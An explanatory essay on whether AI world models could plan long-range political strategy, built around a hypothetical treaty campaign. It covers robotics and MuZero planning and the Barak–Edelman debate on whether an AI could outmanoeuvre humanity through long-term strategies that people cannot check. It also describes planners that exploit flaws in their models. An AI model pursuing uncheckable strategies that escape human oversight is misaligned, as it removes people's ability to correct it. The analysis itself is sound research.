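# Could a world model support global political strategy? Data, prediction error and long horizons

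## World models, planning and horizons

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. The state is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what happens next. In chess, the state is the position on the board plus a few facts such as whose turn it is, and an action is a move. A planner can use a world model to predict the results of a course of action before taking it, and some robots and game-playing programs already work this way. No one yet knows whether a world model of human societies could be made good enough to plan political strategy over years. That depends on what such a model could learn from the available data, and on how its errors grow as the planner looks further ahead.

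In most environments one action can lead to several different next states, so the model has to give probabilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, write the true probabilities as

$$P_{ss'}(a) = P(S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_t = s, A_t = a),$$

the chance that state $s'$ follows when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. By their definition, a world model is any approximation to these numbers whose error stays within some bound. Simpler models predict just one next state, and according to the survey *World Models* (2026) they may blur over a future that is truly uncertain. If a parliament is equally likely to pass a bill or reject it, a model that gives one averaged answer ends up with a half-passed bill, which is the one outcome that will not happen.

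### The planning loop

Robotics gives the clearest picture of how a planner uses a world model. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, describe a robot arm that works towards a single photograph of the finished job. The loop runs like this:

1. The planner proposes many action sequences, each a fixed number of steps long. That number is the planning horizon: how many steps, or how much time, the planner looks ahead.
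2. The model predicts the state after the first action, takes its own prediction as the starting point for the second action, and carries on to the end of the sequence. The simulated future that comes out is a rollout.
3. The planner scores each rollout by how far its last predicted state lies from the goal.
4. It keeps the best sequences, proposes new ones close to them, and after a few rounds settles on a winner.
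5. The robot carries out only the first action. Its cameras record the new scene and the planner starts again, which limits the damage a bad prediction can do.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), which RoboJEPA builds on, uses the same loop. Each decision requires running the model thousands of times, which takes several seconds for the largest version of RoboJEPA.

A longer horizon matters when reaching the goal requires first moving away from it. Zholus and colleagues put a kitchen appliance between the arm and its target. A planner that only picks moves that bring the arm closer will never get round the appliance, and with the smaller models the arm stayed stuck on the wrong side. Many political goals also require a step that looks like a loss, such as a government giving ground on farm subsidies now to win a vote in three years' time. But each extra step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction,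 including its mistakes, so errors can build up as the horizon gets longer.

A planner can also cut the rollout short and estimate how promising the position looks. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a language-model agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts what the agent would observe after each one, and a value function $V$ estimates the chance of eventual success from there. The value of an action is then the expected value of the state it leads to:

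$$Q(s_t, a) = \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t = a].$$

With $V$, a planner can predict one step instead of simulating a long rollout. But $V$ then has to account for everything that might happen later, and estimating that is most of the difficulty in planning a ten-year political campaign.

### Models supplied, learned and implicit

Chess programs can use the rules of the game as their world model. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searched with a game engine that computed the exact board after any legal move, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Its successor, MuZero, had no rules to search with, so it had to learn its own model. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three games. In Go, the learned model still worked well when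 the search ran for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Extra search helped much less on Atari video games, where the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate there.

A learned model can be as good for planning as a perfect one, at least in Go. However, MuZero could play as many practice games as its developers chose to run, and the method did not directly address poker and other games in which players hide information. In politics, a model can be given some rules, such as how many votes a constitution requires for a treaty, but it has to learn how the members will vote.

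Predictive knowledge can also exist without an explicit simulator. Such a simulator takes in a state and an action and returns the next state, and people can inspect all three. A large language model has no component designed for this, but its training text contains many accounts of what people did and what happened as a result. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that learning to predict such text may teach a model something about consequences. Researchers can then ask for that knowledge directly. The prompts in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) instruct a language model to act as the world model of a text-based science environment by predicting the next observation from the history, the current observation and the action just taken. Someone could write the same kind of prompt about a parliament, but Zhu cautions that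 ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

Researchers disagree about how much of a world model these systems contain. In Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, the Berkeley computer scientist Angjoo Kanazawa says they have a very good one that nobody yet understands. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* argues instead that they learn a "bag of heuristics", or disconnected rules of thumb. Its best evidence is a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to navigate Manhattan. The model gave nearly perfect directions between any two points, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. One model trained for one task is weak evidence about the much stronger systems of late 2026.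 It is still the right kind of test, because a political strategy is meant to change the conditions a model learned from, and a model that works only under those conditions would fail once someone acted on the strategy.

There is also a mathematical argument that competence requires a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain one, whatever its design, because an outsider can recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The outsider offers it either-or goals. A competent agent tends to pursue the likelier of the two, and its choices therefore reveal the odds. If the agent can handle goals of up to $n$ stages, and succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, the recovered probabilities are off by at most

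$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an agent achieves 40-stage goals half as often as the best possible agent, its prediction error for an event with a true probability of 50% is at most 16 percentage points. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent therefore cannot be good at long strategies in general without a fairly accurate idea of what its actions lead to.

Those assumptions are strong, since they require that the agent sees the whole state, that the rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that randomize, although the model that an outsider can recover from a randomizing agent is less accurate. Politics also violates the other two conditions, because parties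 and laws change and no one can go back to the week before a lost referendum.

### From tide predictors to robots

The idea is older than artificial intelligence. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head, tries out alternatives on it and picks the best. He compared this to mechanical devices such as Kelvin's tide predictor, which used pulleys to combine oscillations and give the height of the tide. He also warned that any working model is bound to break down somewhere, since it differs from the thing it imitates. In the late 1960s a program called SHRDLU answered questions about a toy world of blocks, but hand-built models could not cope with realistic settings, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them by the late 1980s, as Quanta Magazine recounts. Machine learning revived the idea. MuZero appeared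 in 2019, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued for learned world models in a 2022 position paper, and in April 2025 *Nature* published results on DreamerV3, an agent that improves its behaviour by practising in imagined futures. Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system released in 2025, generated scenes that a user could explore, but they stayed coherent for only a few minutes, according to Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), announced in September, generates up to a minute of video and reconstructs real places in three dimensions. RoboJEPA followed in October. These newer systems model games and physical scenes, and none of them models a society.

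Others had tried to model societies long before. Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, answered the objection that nobody knows enough to do it. Legislators already act on the models in their heads, Forrester argued, so there is "only a choice among alternative models". In Forrester's simulation of a city, the effects of four common urban programmes, including job creation and low-cost housing, ranged from neutral to highly detrimental. That result followed from the simulation's assumptions and can't show that they were right. The point about mental models still holds, and it suggests that a political world model can fairly be judged against experienced diplomats, who are also often wrong.

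### A treaty in forty steps

*Against the Monolithic Wireless World Model* (2026), a paper about mobile networks, argues that a "world model" is only a metaphor until someone specifies the state, the actions, the horizon and the objective. This applies equally to politics. Here is a specification for an invented case. One hundred governments have signed a climate treaty, which takes effect once 60 of them ratify it. A coalition of supporters wants to reach 60 ratifications within ten years, and plans in 40 quarterly steps.

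Each quarter the coalition picks an action: offer loans to a wavering government, call a summit, threaten a tariff, court an opposition party, or wait. Even with only these five options, there are $5^{40}$ possible plans over 40 quarters, about $9 \times 10^{27}$, so the planner can only sample them. The state includes the progress of the bill in every capital, the seats each party holds, energy prices, public opinion, and what each leader privately intends.

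The treaty differs from chess on that last item, because the coalition never observes intentions. It can only hold what Zhu calls a belief state, a probability for each possible state given everything it has seen and done so far. A chess program also faces only one opponent, while the coalition faces 100 governments, each with its own voters, rivals and plans, and the model has to predict how all of them will react. Delay makes learning hard too. A loan offered in the third quarter may affect a vote in the fifteenth, and if an election and a recession have come in between, nobody can easily tell what the loan did.

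The coalition also gets only one attempt. The data for RoboJEPA consisted of about 2.9 million recorded episodes of robots at work, while ten years of treaty diplomacy produce 40 transitions and one final outcome. Other treaties offer some guidance, but they had different members and stakes, and as Zhu observes, many real situations cannot return to identical starting conditions for another try.

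### Forecasts, effects and choices

People often ask whether politics is predictable as though that were one question. For the coalition it is at least three.

A forecast here is an estimate of the chance that 60 countries will have ratified a treaty by the end of year ten, if events take their course. It should be judged against a baseline, which is a forecast that takes little skill, such as "no change" or the historical frequency of an event. If, for example, 40 out of every 100 comparable treaties took effect within ten years, anyone can answer 40%, so a model is useful only if it forecasts more accurately than that.

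The coalition needs to know how much the chance of ratification would rise if it offered a certain government loans in year two. This is an interventional prediction, a prediction of what would happen if someone acted, and skill at forecasting doesn't guarantee skill at making it. Zhu separates models that take the action as an input from passive ones, which average over whatever people happened to do in the data. Suppose past coalitions offered loans mainly to governments that were about to refuse, and the loans helped a little. A passive model would learn that loans go with refusal. It might forecast fairly well, but a planner that relied on it would withhold loans where they were useful. A campaign might also know that a loan offer adds about five points of support in a legislature and still be unable to predict whether the treaty will pass, because elections and energy prices matter more.

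To help a coalition choose a good plan, the model only has to rank the options correctly. If it gives one plan a 30% chance and another 20%, and the true figures are 55% and 45%, both estimates are 25 points too low, but the coalition still picks the better plan. A highly accurate model can also be useless if, for example, it is right about 95 of the 100 governments but wrong about the five that decide whether the count reaches 60. Zhu makes the general point that a model may predict observations accurately but miss whatever matters most for choosing an action.

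Robotics researchers make similar distinctions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses "controllable" for models whose predictions respond correctly to interventions and "actionable" for those that measurably improve decisions or learning, and notes that a merely "plausible" future establishes neither. Plausibility is also a lower bar than accuracy, since a story about the treaty can be believable but false. An argument that rules out long-range strategy because long-range forecasts fail must therefore also show that nobody can predict the effects of interventions or rank plans.

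## The argument that unpredictability limits long-range strategy

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that superhuman intelligence would help much less with long-range strategy than with engineering or medicine. They were answering the fear that an AI with long-term goals of its own could outmanoeuvre humanity. They accept that AI will overtake people in many fields, including software engineering and parts of science, but they doubt the value of "three-dimensional chess", meaning elaborate plans that no human could follow.

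The essay is informal, but its reasoning about strategy comes down to four steps:

1. A long-range strategy works by predicting what actions will lead to over years.
2. The further ahead anyone predicts, the larger the error, until it levels off at the error of a simple baseline.
3. Past that point, extra intelligence or data adds little.
4. So a superior long-range planner would gain little over people who have AI to help with short-range tasks.

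Barak and Edelman sketch the error as a curve that rises and then levels off, and they label the sketch a cartoon. The predictability horizon is the time at which the curve levels off. Beyond it, the best available forecast does no better than the baseline.

A made-up example puts numbers on the curve. Suppose a president's approval rating drifts back towards its long-run average, so that 80% of any gap remains after each quarter, while random events push it about. Someone who always forecasts the average will have a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. The best possible forecast, made $h$ quarters ahead by someone who knows today's rating and the rule it follows, has a mean squared error of

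$$E(h) = \sigma^2\,(1 - 0.8^{2h}).$$

One quarter ahead, a forecast based on complete knowledge of the present has 64% less error than the baseline, which uses only the average. The reduction falls to 17% a year ahead and about 1% after two and a half years.

Skill also adds little on very easy questions, where a rule of thumb is good enough. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip both the easy "clocklike" questions and the hopelessly "cloud-like" ones and work on those in between. They expect AI to be most useful in a similar middle range, at a horizon that is not too long.

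Barak and Edelman's main evidence that real systems become harder to predict over longer horizons is the weather. Forecasts have improved a great deal over the decades, but their accuracy still falls sharply with lead time, and heavy computation helps only over days to weeks. They write that macroeconomic forecasting seems to follow the same pattern, but give no figures. This is weak support for a claim about politics. The treaty coalition can't use it to work out whether its world becomes unpredictable after three months or thirty years, and the answer may differ between a cabinet reshuffle and a country's dependence on coal. Barak and Edelman claim only that small differences at the start can matter a great deal later, not that societies meet the formal definition of a chaotic system.

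People who make this argument also see an obstacle in training. Suppose a system learns by trial and error and gets a reward only after $H$ steps, and each step has a probability $p$ of leading to a dead end. The chance that an attempt reaches the reward is then $(1-p)^H$. With a 10% risk per quarter, only about 1.5% of attempts at a 40-quarter treaty campaign would reach the reward, and a coalition gets only one attempt. This obstacle is less serious for a planner that can learn from progress along the way, such as each new ratification.

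### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman also argue that if long-range decisions reward intelligence less, the people who make them should be less exceptional on intelligence tests than doctors or lawyers. Their evidence comes from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked Swedish army entrance tests to later careers for men born between 1951 and 1980. The army tested around 90% of these men, nearly all at 18 or 19. A written test gave each a cognitive score from 1 to 9. Those who scored at least 5 also had an interview with a psychologist, who gave them a leadership score for qualities such as social maturity, perseverance and emotional stability.

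| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score | Years of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 13.9 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 14.8 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 17.0 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 20.4 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 17.1 |

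Barak and Edelman made the conversion into standard deviations. The heads of large firms earned about three times as much as the doctors, despite lower cognitive scores. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. They find it implausible that firms are making a mistake and should hire cleverer people, given how much firms pay.

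The test could not have detected leaders of that kind, though, because its top mark of 9 goes to everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average, the best 4%. Even if every head of a large firm had been a genius, the group would have scored only 2 on Barak and Edelman's scale. Their average of 6.7 does show that many of them fell short of the top mark.

Another, simpler explanation for the ranking is that medicine and economics select people through years of exams. In the Swedish data, the correlation between schooling and cognitive score is 0.51. On the leadership score, the heads of large firms come first and the economists last. People chosen for a job that requires several qualities at once will usually be less extreme on each. Jeffrey Heninger points out in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that a trade-off between intelligence and something like charisma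 would explain the Swedish scores.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose firms pick the top 1% of people on the sum of four independent, equally weighted qualities, one of which is intelligence. Those people will be about 2.7 standard deviations above average on the total but only 1.3 on intelligence. The sum would need about ten such qualities to bring the intelligence figure down to the 0.85 of the large-firm heads. So the scores suggest that those who choose leaders give test intelligence a modest weight, but they don't show that it has no value in the job.

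Within each career, the pattern is reversed. Unsuccessful council candidates average 5.5, councillors 5.9, mayors 6.2 and members of parliament 6.4. Heads of the smallest firms in the data average 5.8, and the average rises with firm size. Barak and Edelman assume, when they compare occupations, that larger responsibilities involve longer horizons and more people. If that also holds within a career, longer horizons go with higher scores here.

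The most serious gap is that the data show only who got each job, without measuring how well they did it. A direct test of the claim would compare the long-run results of mayors with high and low scores. Even that would cover only the human range, and a planner that can follow 100 legislatures at once and simulate thousands of campaigns differs from a mayor by much more than mayors differ from each other. Edelman later agreed with a critic that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay.

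### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman compare a firm run entirely by AI with one whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers, to show why people with short-range AI could keep up. They call a goal short-term if others can judge the work on its own merits, as engineers can test the design of a bridge before anyone builds it. Nobody can judge a long-term strategy with confidence, such as one for raising a country's GDP over a generation, until someone has carried it out.

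An AI adviser has to explain how each decision, such as selling at a loss to gain market share, will improve something people can measure. An AI chief executive could follow a strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess program that gives up its queen because it has found a good reply to every possible response. The company's board would have to trust it for years. Barak and Edelman think that such plans work in chess but fail in a world where so many events are unpredictable. If a plan has a short explanation, people can understand and use it too, since checking an argument is usually easier than finding it.

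They admit they can't rule out a third possibility, an AI with something like a great executive's gut feeling, whose decisions work out even though it can't explain them. They saw no evidence for this in the AI of 2022. A human government might also fail to use a good explanation, perhaps because it arrives too late or the plan is unpopular.

Barak and Edelman allow that an adviser could simulate the effects of decisions. If the coalition's diplomats used a world model to compare a loan with a tariff, and the model's reasons made sense to them, Barak and Edelman would count this as AI advice. They consider such advice plausible, though less well supported than AI engineering. Their argument is aimed at a planner that would beat those diplomats by a wide margin through strategies the diplomats could not check.

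### Systems that never settle down

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, the state stays within bounds and the probabilities of its possible values converge to a fixed long-run distribution. The starting point then no longer matters, much as in the approval rating example. Wealth and technology have no bound on the scale that matters here. They have grown for a very long time without settling into a fixed distribution, so a planner can aim to accumulate them.

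A policy can make a large difference when its effects accumulate. If a reform raises a country's growth rate from 2% to 2.5% a year and the change lasts, the economy will be about 22% larger after 40 years than it would have been without the reform. Recessions will make the size of the economy hard to forecast with or without the reform, but the reform's effect will keep growing, unlike the effect of a good week of news on an approval rating, which fades.

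Barak replied that one can split such a system into two parts. The predictable part keeps changing, but a fairly simple rule, such as extending the trend, describes it about as well as anything can. The rest is chaotic and amounts to noise in the long run. He added that highly complex rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, and that theorems about functions of yes-or-no inputs support this.

Suppose a planner has 101 independent yes-or-no facts, each as likely to be true as false, and 5% of its information is wrong. A rule that depends on one fact gives the right answer 95% of the time. A rule that depends on whether the number of true facts is odd or even does no better than a coin toss, because a single mistake reverses the answer. Intricate chains of move and countermove can be fragile in the same way. But a rule that depends on whether most of the facts are true still gives the right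 answer about 86% of the time, even though it uses all of them. Counting likely ratifications of the treaty is much more like the majority rule than the odd-or-even rule. Barak is right that elaborate plans can be fragile, but a plan can use a huge amount of data without depending on every detail being right.

Kosoy disagreed, answering that the world contains processes that run at many speeds and affect one another. A planner can start from the slowest and work backwards, choosing what the faster ones need to do at each stage. The treaty coalition might first consider how energy costs and the age of the electorate will change over the decade. Only slow variables like these need a ten-year forecast. The coalition could then decide which kinds of government to win over in which years, and leave the wording of each offer until the month it is due.

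Barak suggested calling a strategy purely long-term if no combination of short-term measures of progress can explain it. Most slow-first plans would fail this test, since the coalition could point to the members it had gained or the power stations its loans had paid for. These plans may therefore not be the kind of strategy Barak and Edelman had in mind, so Kosoy and Barak may disagree mainly about which strategies a human with good advisers could also find, and less about which ones work.

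### How much advantage remains

In an analysis published by AI Impacts, which studies the likely effects of advanced AI, Heninger agrees that chaos limits some abilities. But he thinks what counts as a long horizon depends on the kind of system. He notes that nobody can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, while the slow convection of rock inside the Earth, which may also be chaotic, is probably predictable for 100,000 years or more.

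Heninger's main correction concerns how much intelligence helps. Barak and Edelman's sketch implies that matching the best possible forecast takes only limited skill once the horizon is long. Heninger replies that finding the right rules of thumb for a chaotic system, and knowing when to use them, can be very hard. The marginal benefit of intelligence, meaning how much each extra unit improves the result, falls but need not reach zero. He concludes that the gap between an AI and a person may be smaller than one might expect, but that the argument does not show that it is close to zero. He also doubts that people with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

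If a better planner raised the chance of success by only five percentage points per campaign, a government that ran 20 campaigns would win one more of them on average. That would matter a lot to a foreign ministry, though it would be far from the total dominance that Barak and Edelman set out to refute. A planner that "gains little" by their standard could therefore still gain enough to be useful to the coalition.

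*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that many arguments from chaos would imply that long-range planning is useless for people too, yet people do plan and sometimes succeed. Anyone who thinks AI can't do much better therefore has to believe that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that human knowledge will keep growing. Barak and Edelman have a partial defence, since they claim that extra intelligence adds little to planning, not that planning is useless. They still need a reason to think that humans are already near the limit, and the Swedish scores are too weak to provide it.

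A planner can also avoid depending on things it can't predict. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that fundamental sources of uncertainty prevent any intelligence from knowing important facts about the future. One reader replied in a comment that a capable system would come up with plans that don't need those facts. A coalition that can't tell which of two parties will win an election can make an offer that suits both. Greater intelligence might well make a planner better at recognizing which predictions a plan can do without.

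### A prediction about geopolitics

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The comparison includes people who work in teams and use simple automated tools. They argue that computers easily beat people at chess because human limitations such as slow calculation matter a great deal there, and that few real-world tasks are like chess in this respect.

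Barak and Edelman expect skill to stop helping at long horizons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained people are already close to the best possible performance on geopolitical questions in general. They attribute this to irreducible error, which remains however good the forecaster is because events are partly random. The Brier score measures forecasting error as the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, so lower scores are better. If a candidate truly has a 70% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average and one who says 60% will score 0.22, so knowing the exact odds improves the score by only 0.01.

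But races that everyone rates at 70–30 may be more predictable than they look. Suppose better information would divide them into two equal groups, with the favourite having a 95% chance in one and a 45% chance in the other. A forecaster who could tell the groups apart would score about 0.15. Part of what looked like chance would then be ignorance, and no one can tell how large that part is just by looking at current forecasts.

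In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI and expects very rapid progress, agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit on accuracy should lie at the human level. It also doubts that there is a single human level. In 1980, it argues, people would have taken professional pundits to be the best possible forecasters. By 2010 the best were Tetlock's "superforecasters", individuals with unusually good records, and by 2020 they were teams of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor put the limit at teams with simple tools, which were the best forecasters anyone had seen when they wrote.

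That history is a good reason to distrust any claim that today's record is the last. But records can keep falling by smaller and smaller margins, as they do in sprinting, so the history doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the remaining room may not be large. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their prediction needs to be more precise. They are not sure how much to allow for known human weaknesses, such as stating probabilities that don't match how often things happen. Forecasting contests can test the prediction once someone defines a meaningful lead. Even if it holds, it covers only forecasts, not interventional predictions.

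### Which premises are empirical

Whether long-range strategy requires predicting distant consequences depends mostly on what counts as a strategy. Prediction of that kind is necessary if a strategy must specify a reply to every countermove for ten years. But a coalition that builds up money and allies and waits for friendly governments to take office is also following a strategy, and it needs only the much safer prediction that some such governments will take office.

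The claim that a model's error grows until it matches a baseline's is empirical, and researchers have to test it separately for each quantity. The result can depend on which baseline and measure of error they choose. A model might stop beating the baseline at forecasting the exact number of ratifications beyond two years ahead, but still be better at identifying the five governments most likely to waver six years ahead.

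The claim that intelligence and data add little beyond that point is true by definition if "that point" means when the best possible forecast no longer beats the baseline. But nobody can observe the best possible forecast. People can only measure when existing forecasts stop beating the baseline, and how much later that would happen with better models or data is an empirical question.

The conclusion also requires that better forecasting of outcomes be the only way a planner can outdo its rivals. Whether a model can still rank plans correctly beyond the predictability horizon is an empirical question too, and it can't be answered with weather records or the test scores of Swedish mayors.

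## How much detail a plan needs from its model

A world model is detailed enough for a decision if the plan it recommends is nearly as good as the best plan available. Write $V(\pi)$ for the true chance that plan $\pi$ succeeds, $\pi^*$ for the best available plan and $\hat\pi$ for the plan that the model ranks first. The model is adequate if

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the loss that the planner is willing to accept. The left-hand side is the planner's regret. The treaty coalition might accept a regret of two percentage points, for example, if it would lose more by waiting a year for a better model.

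If the model's estimate for every plan is within $e$ of the truth, regret can't exceed $2e$. In the worst case, the model overestimates the chosen plan by $e$ and underestimates the best one by $e$. Regret is often smaller, because errors that affect all plans equally cancel out.

By this definition, nobody can call a model adequate without saying what it is for. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) similarly argues that, for robots, a model's fidelity is well defined only relative to a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and a set of value functions.

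### Ten likely steps or two coin tosses

Suppose the coalition can choose between two plans. Plan A needs ten governments to agree, and the model gives each a 90% chance. Plan B needs only two, with a 50% chance each. If the decisions are independent, the chances of success are

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.349 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5^2 = 0.25,$$

so the model recommends plan A. But if the true figure for each of A's steps is 85%, plan A succeeds only 19.7% of the time and plan B is better. By choosing A, the coalition gives up 5.3 percentage points, or about a fifth of the chance it could have had.

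The two plans are equally good when each of A's steps has a chance of $0.25^{1/10}$, or about 87.1%. The model can therefore overestimate those steps by almost three points and still rank the plans correctly. The ranking is less sensitive to errors in plan B, whose steps would have to be 59% likely, nine points above the model's estimate, for B to overtake A. Underestimating A's steps would do no harm, because A would still be the better plan.

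A researcher needs about 400 comparable cases to estimate a rate of 90% to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, and few kinds of diplomatic offer have been made that often. A coalition that could switch to plan B after an early refusal would lose less if its first choice were wrong.

The model also has to capture whether the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the political climate is equally likely to be good or bad, and each government agrees with probability 98% in a good climate and 82% in a bad one. Each step is still 90% likely on average, but plan A now succeeds about 48% of the time, because a good climate makes all ten governments more likely to agree. A model could have the right average probability for every government and still be wrong about the plan by 13 points if it treated their decisions as independent.

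### Errors that reach the decision

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested directly whether planning depends more on a model's total error or on which parts of the state the model gets wrong. They built a small grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six describe distractions, such as an object that moves at random. Wang and colleagues added noise to a perfect model, sometimes to the numbers that matter and sometimes to the distractions, and gave every version the same planner. Two of the versions had total errors within 1% of each other. The version with errors in the distractions reached the goal 97% of the time, while the version with errors in the numbers that matter reached it 37% of the time.

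Even errors in the important numbers did no harm until they were large enough to put the agent in the wrong square, at which point success collapsed. Votes in a legislature have a similar threshold. If a bill needs a simple majority, it doesn't matter whether a model predicts 58% or 62% support, but the difference between 49% and 51% determines whether the bill passes.

Which errors matter depends on the task. In a second version of the game, a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two exits was safe, and the success rate with a model that misread the colour fell from 97% to 82%. For the same reason, a model that had worked well for the coalition on one treaty could fail on the next.

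This would help political planners if they knew in advance which details mattered. Wang and colleagues knew because they had designed the game, and their attempt to estimate from data which details mattered failed. Among models that had to learn the game, even the error on the relevant numbers was a poor guide to whether a planner using the model would succeed. One model learned from random moves, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that picking up the key leaves the agent holding it, and the planner using it succeeded 0% of the time. Some decisive political events are also rare in the data, such as the collapse of a governing coalition a week before a vote.

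Leaving out everything that seemed irrelevant made the results worse. A model that predicted only the six important numbers succeeded 4% of the time, because its rollouts drifted into situations unlike any in its training data. Keeping all twelve numbers and giving extra weight to the rare key and door events raised success to 79%.

Researchers have found similar gaps in larger models. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports that cutting one-step error by 93% in one simulated environment improved planning less than cutting it by 0.3% in another. Those models were still small, with 15 million parameters. According to *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), a model can fit the rewards in its data well and still badly mispredict the effects of interventions.

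Planning can also make a model's flaws more harmful, because a planner picks whatever plan scores well, even if it does so only because the model is wrong. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) warns that an agent may seek out the few states in which an otherwise accurate model is wrong. If a model wrongly predicted that one obscure threat would make any parliament ratify, the coalition's planner would probably find that threat and build a campaign on it.

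Planning with a poor enough model can be worse than planning with none. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared several planners in a small simulated project. A planner that looked ahead using a language model as its simulator scored 0, while a simple rule with no model scored 5.0 and random choices averaged 3.8. The program treated replies it could not read as "nothing changes", which may account for part of the zero. With a simulator written as computer code, the planner scored 7.5, the same as with the true rules.

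### Value equivalence and MuZero

If only some errors matter, developers can train a model to avoid those and ignore the rest. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. Many planners work out how good a state is by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right].$$

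Here $\pi$ is a policy, $A$ is the action it chooses in state $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward and $S'$ is the next state. The function $v$ gives the value of each state, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in the set. A planner that uses its model only for this calculation makes the same plans with either one.

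Suppose the parliament is equally likely to pass a bill or reject it, and the treaty has a 60% chance of success if the bill passes and 20% if it fails. A model with these probabilities gives the treaty a 40% chance before the vote. A second model wrongly predicts that parliament will certainly end in deadlock, and gives the treaty a 40% chance after a deadlock. The two models are value equivalent for the treaty, even though the deadlock never happens. They stop being equivalent when the planner adds a second goal, such as keeping the present government in office. If the government has a 70% chance of surviving after either vote but only 30% after a deadlock, the second model's estimate of its survival is 40 points too low.

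Each added goal or policy rules out more models. Grimm and colleagues proved that if the list of policies and value functions is rich enough, only the true model is left. A world with 100 states and five actions has 49,500 free transition probabilities, or degrees of freedom. By their bound, a model that must give the right answers for 50 independent value functions, under every policy, still has up to 25,000 degrees of freedom, and with 100 such functions it has none.

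With a shorter list, a simple model may be enough. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state as well as possible, on tasks such as catching a falling object. The models trained for value equivalence generally led to better decisions, especially when the models were too small to represent everything.

MuZero is the best-known system of this type. At each imagined step, its model predicts the immediate reward, the move that a search would favour and the eventual result. Its training does not require the internal state to match the real board, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent whatever rules lead to accurate planning. A political equivalent might rank the coalition's offers correctly without tracking any recognizable parties or ministers,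 but diplomats would find it hard to check.

MuZero's model is less general than this suggests. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained MuZero on three simple games and compared its predictions with the real rules. The predictions were good for a few steps of MuZero's usual play, but got worse over more steps and for moves MuZero would rarely choose. Early versions of the model also evaluated the better strategies MuZero found later poorly, at least in two of the games.

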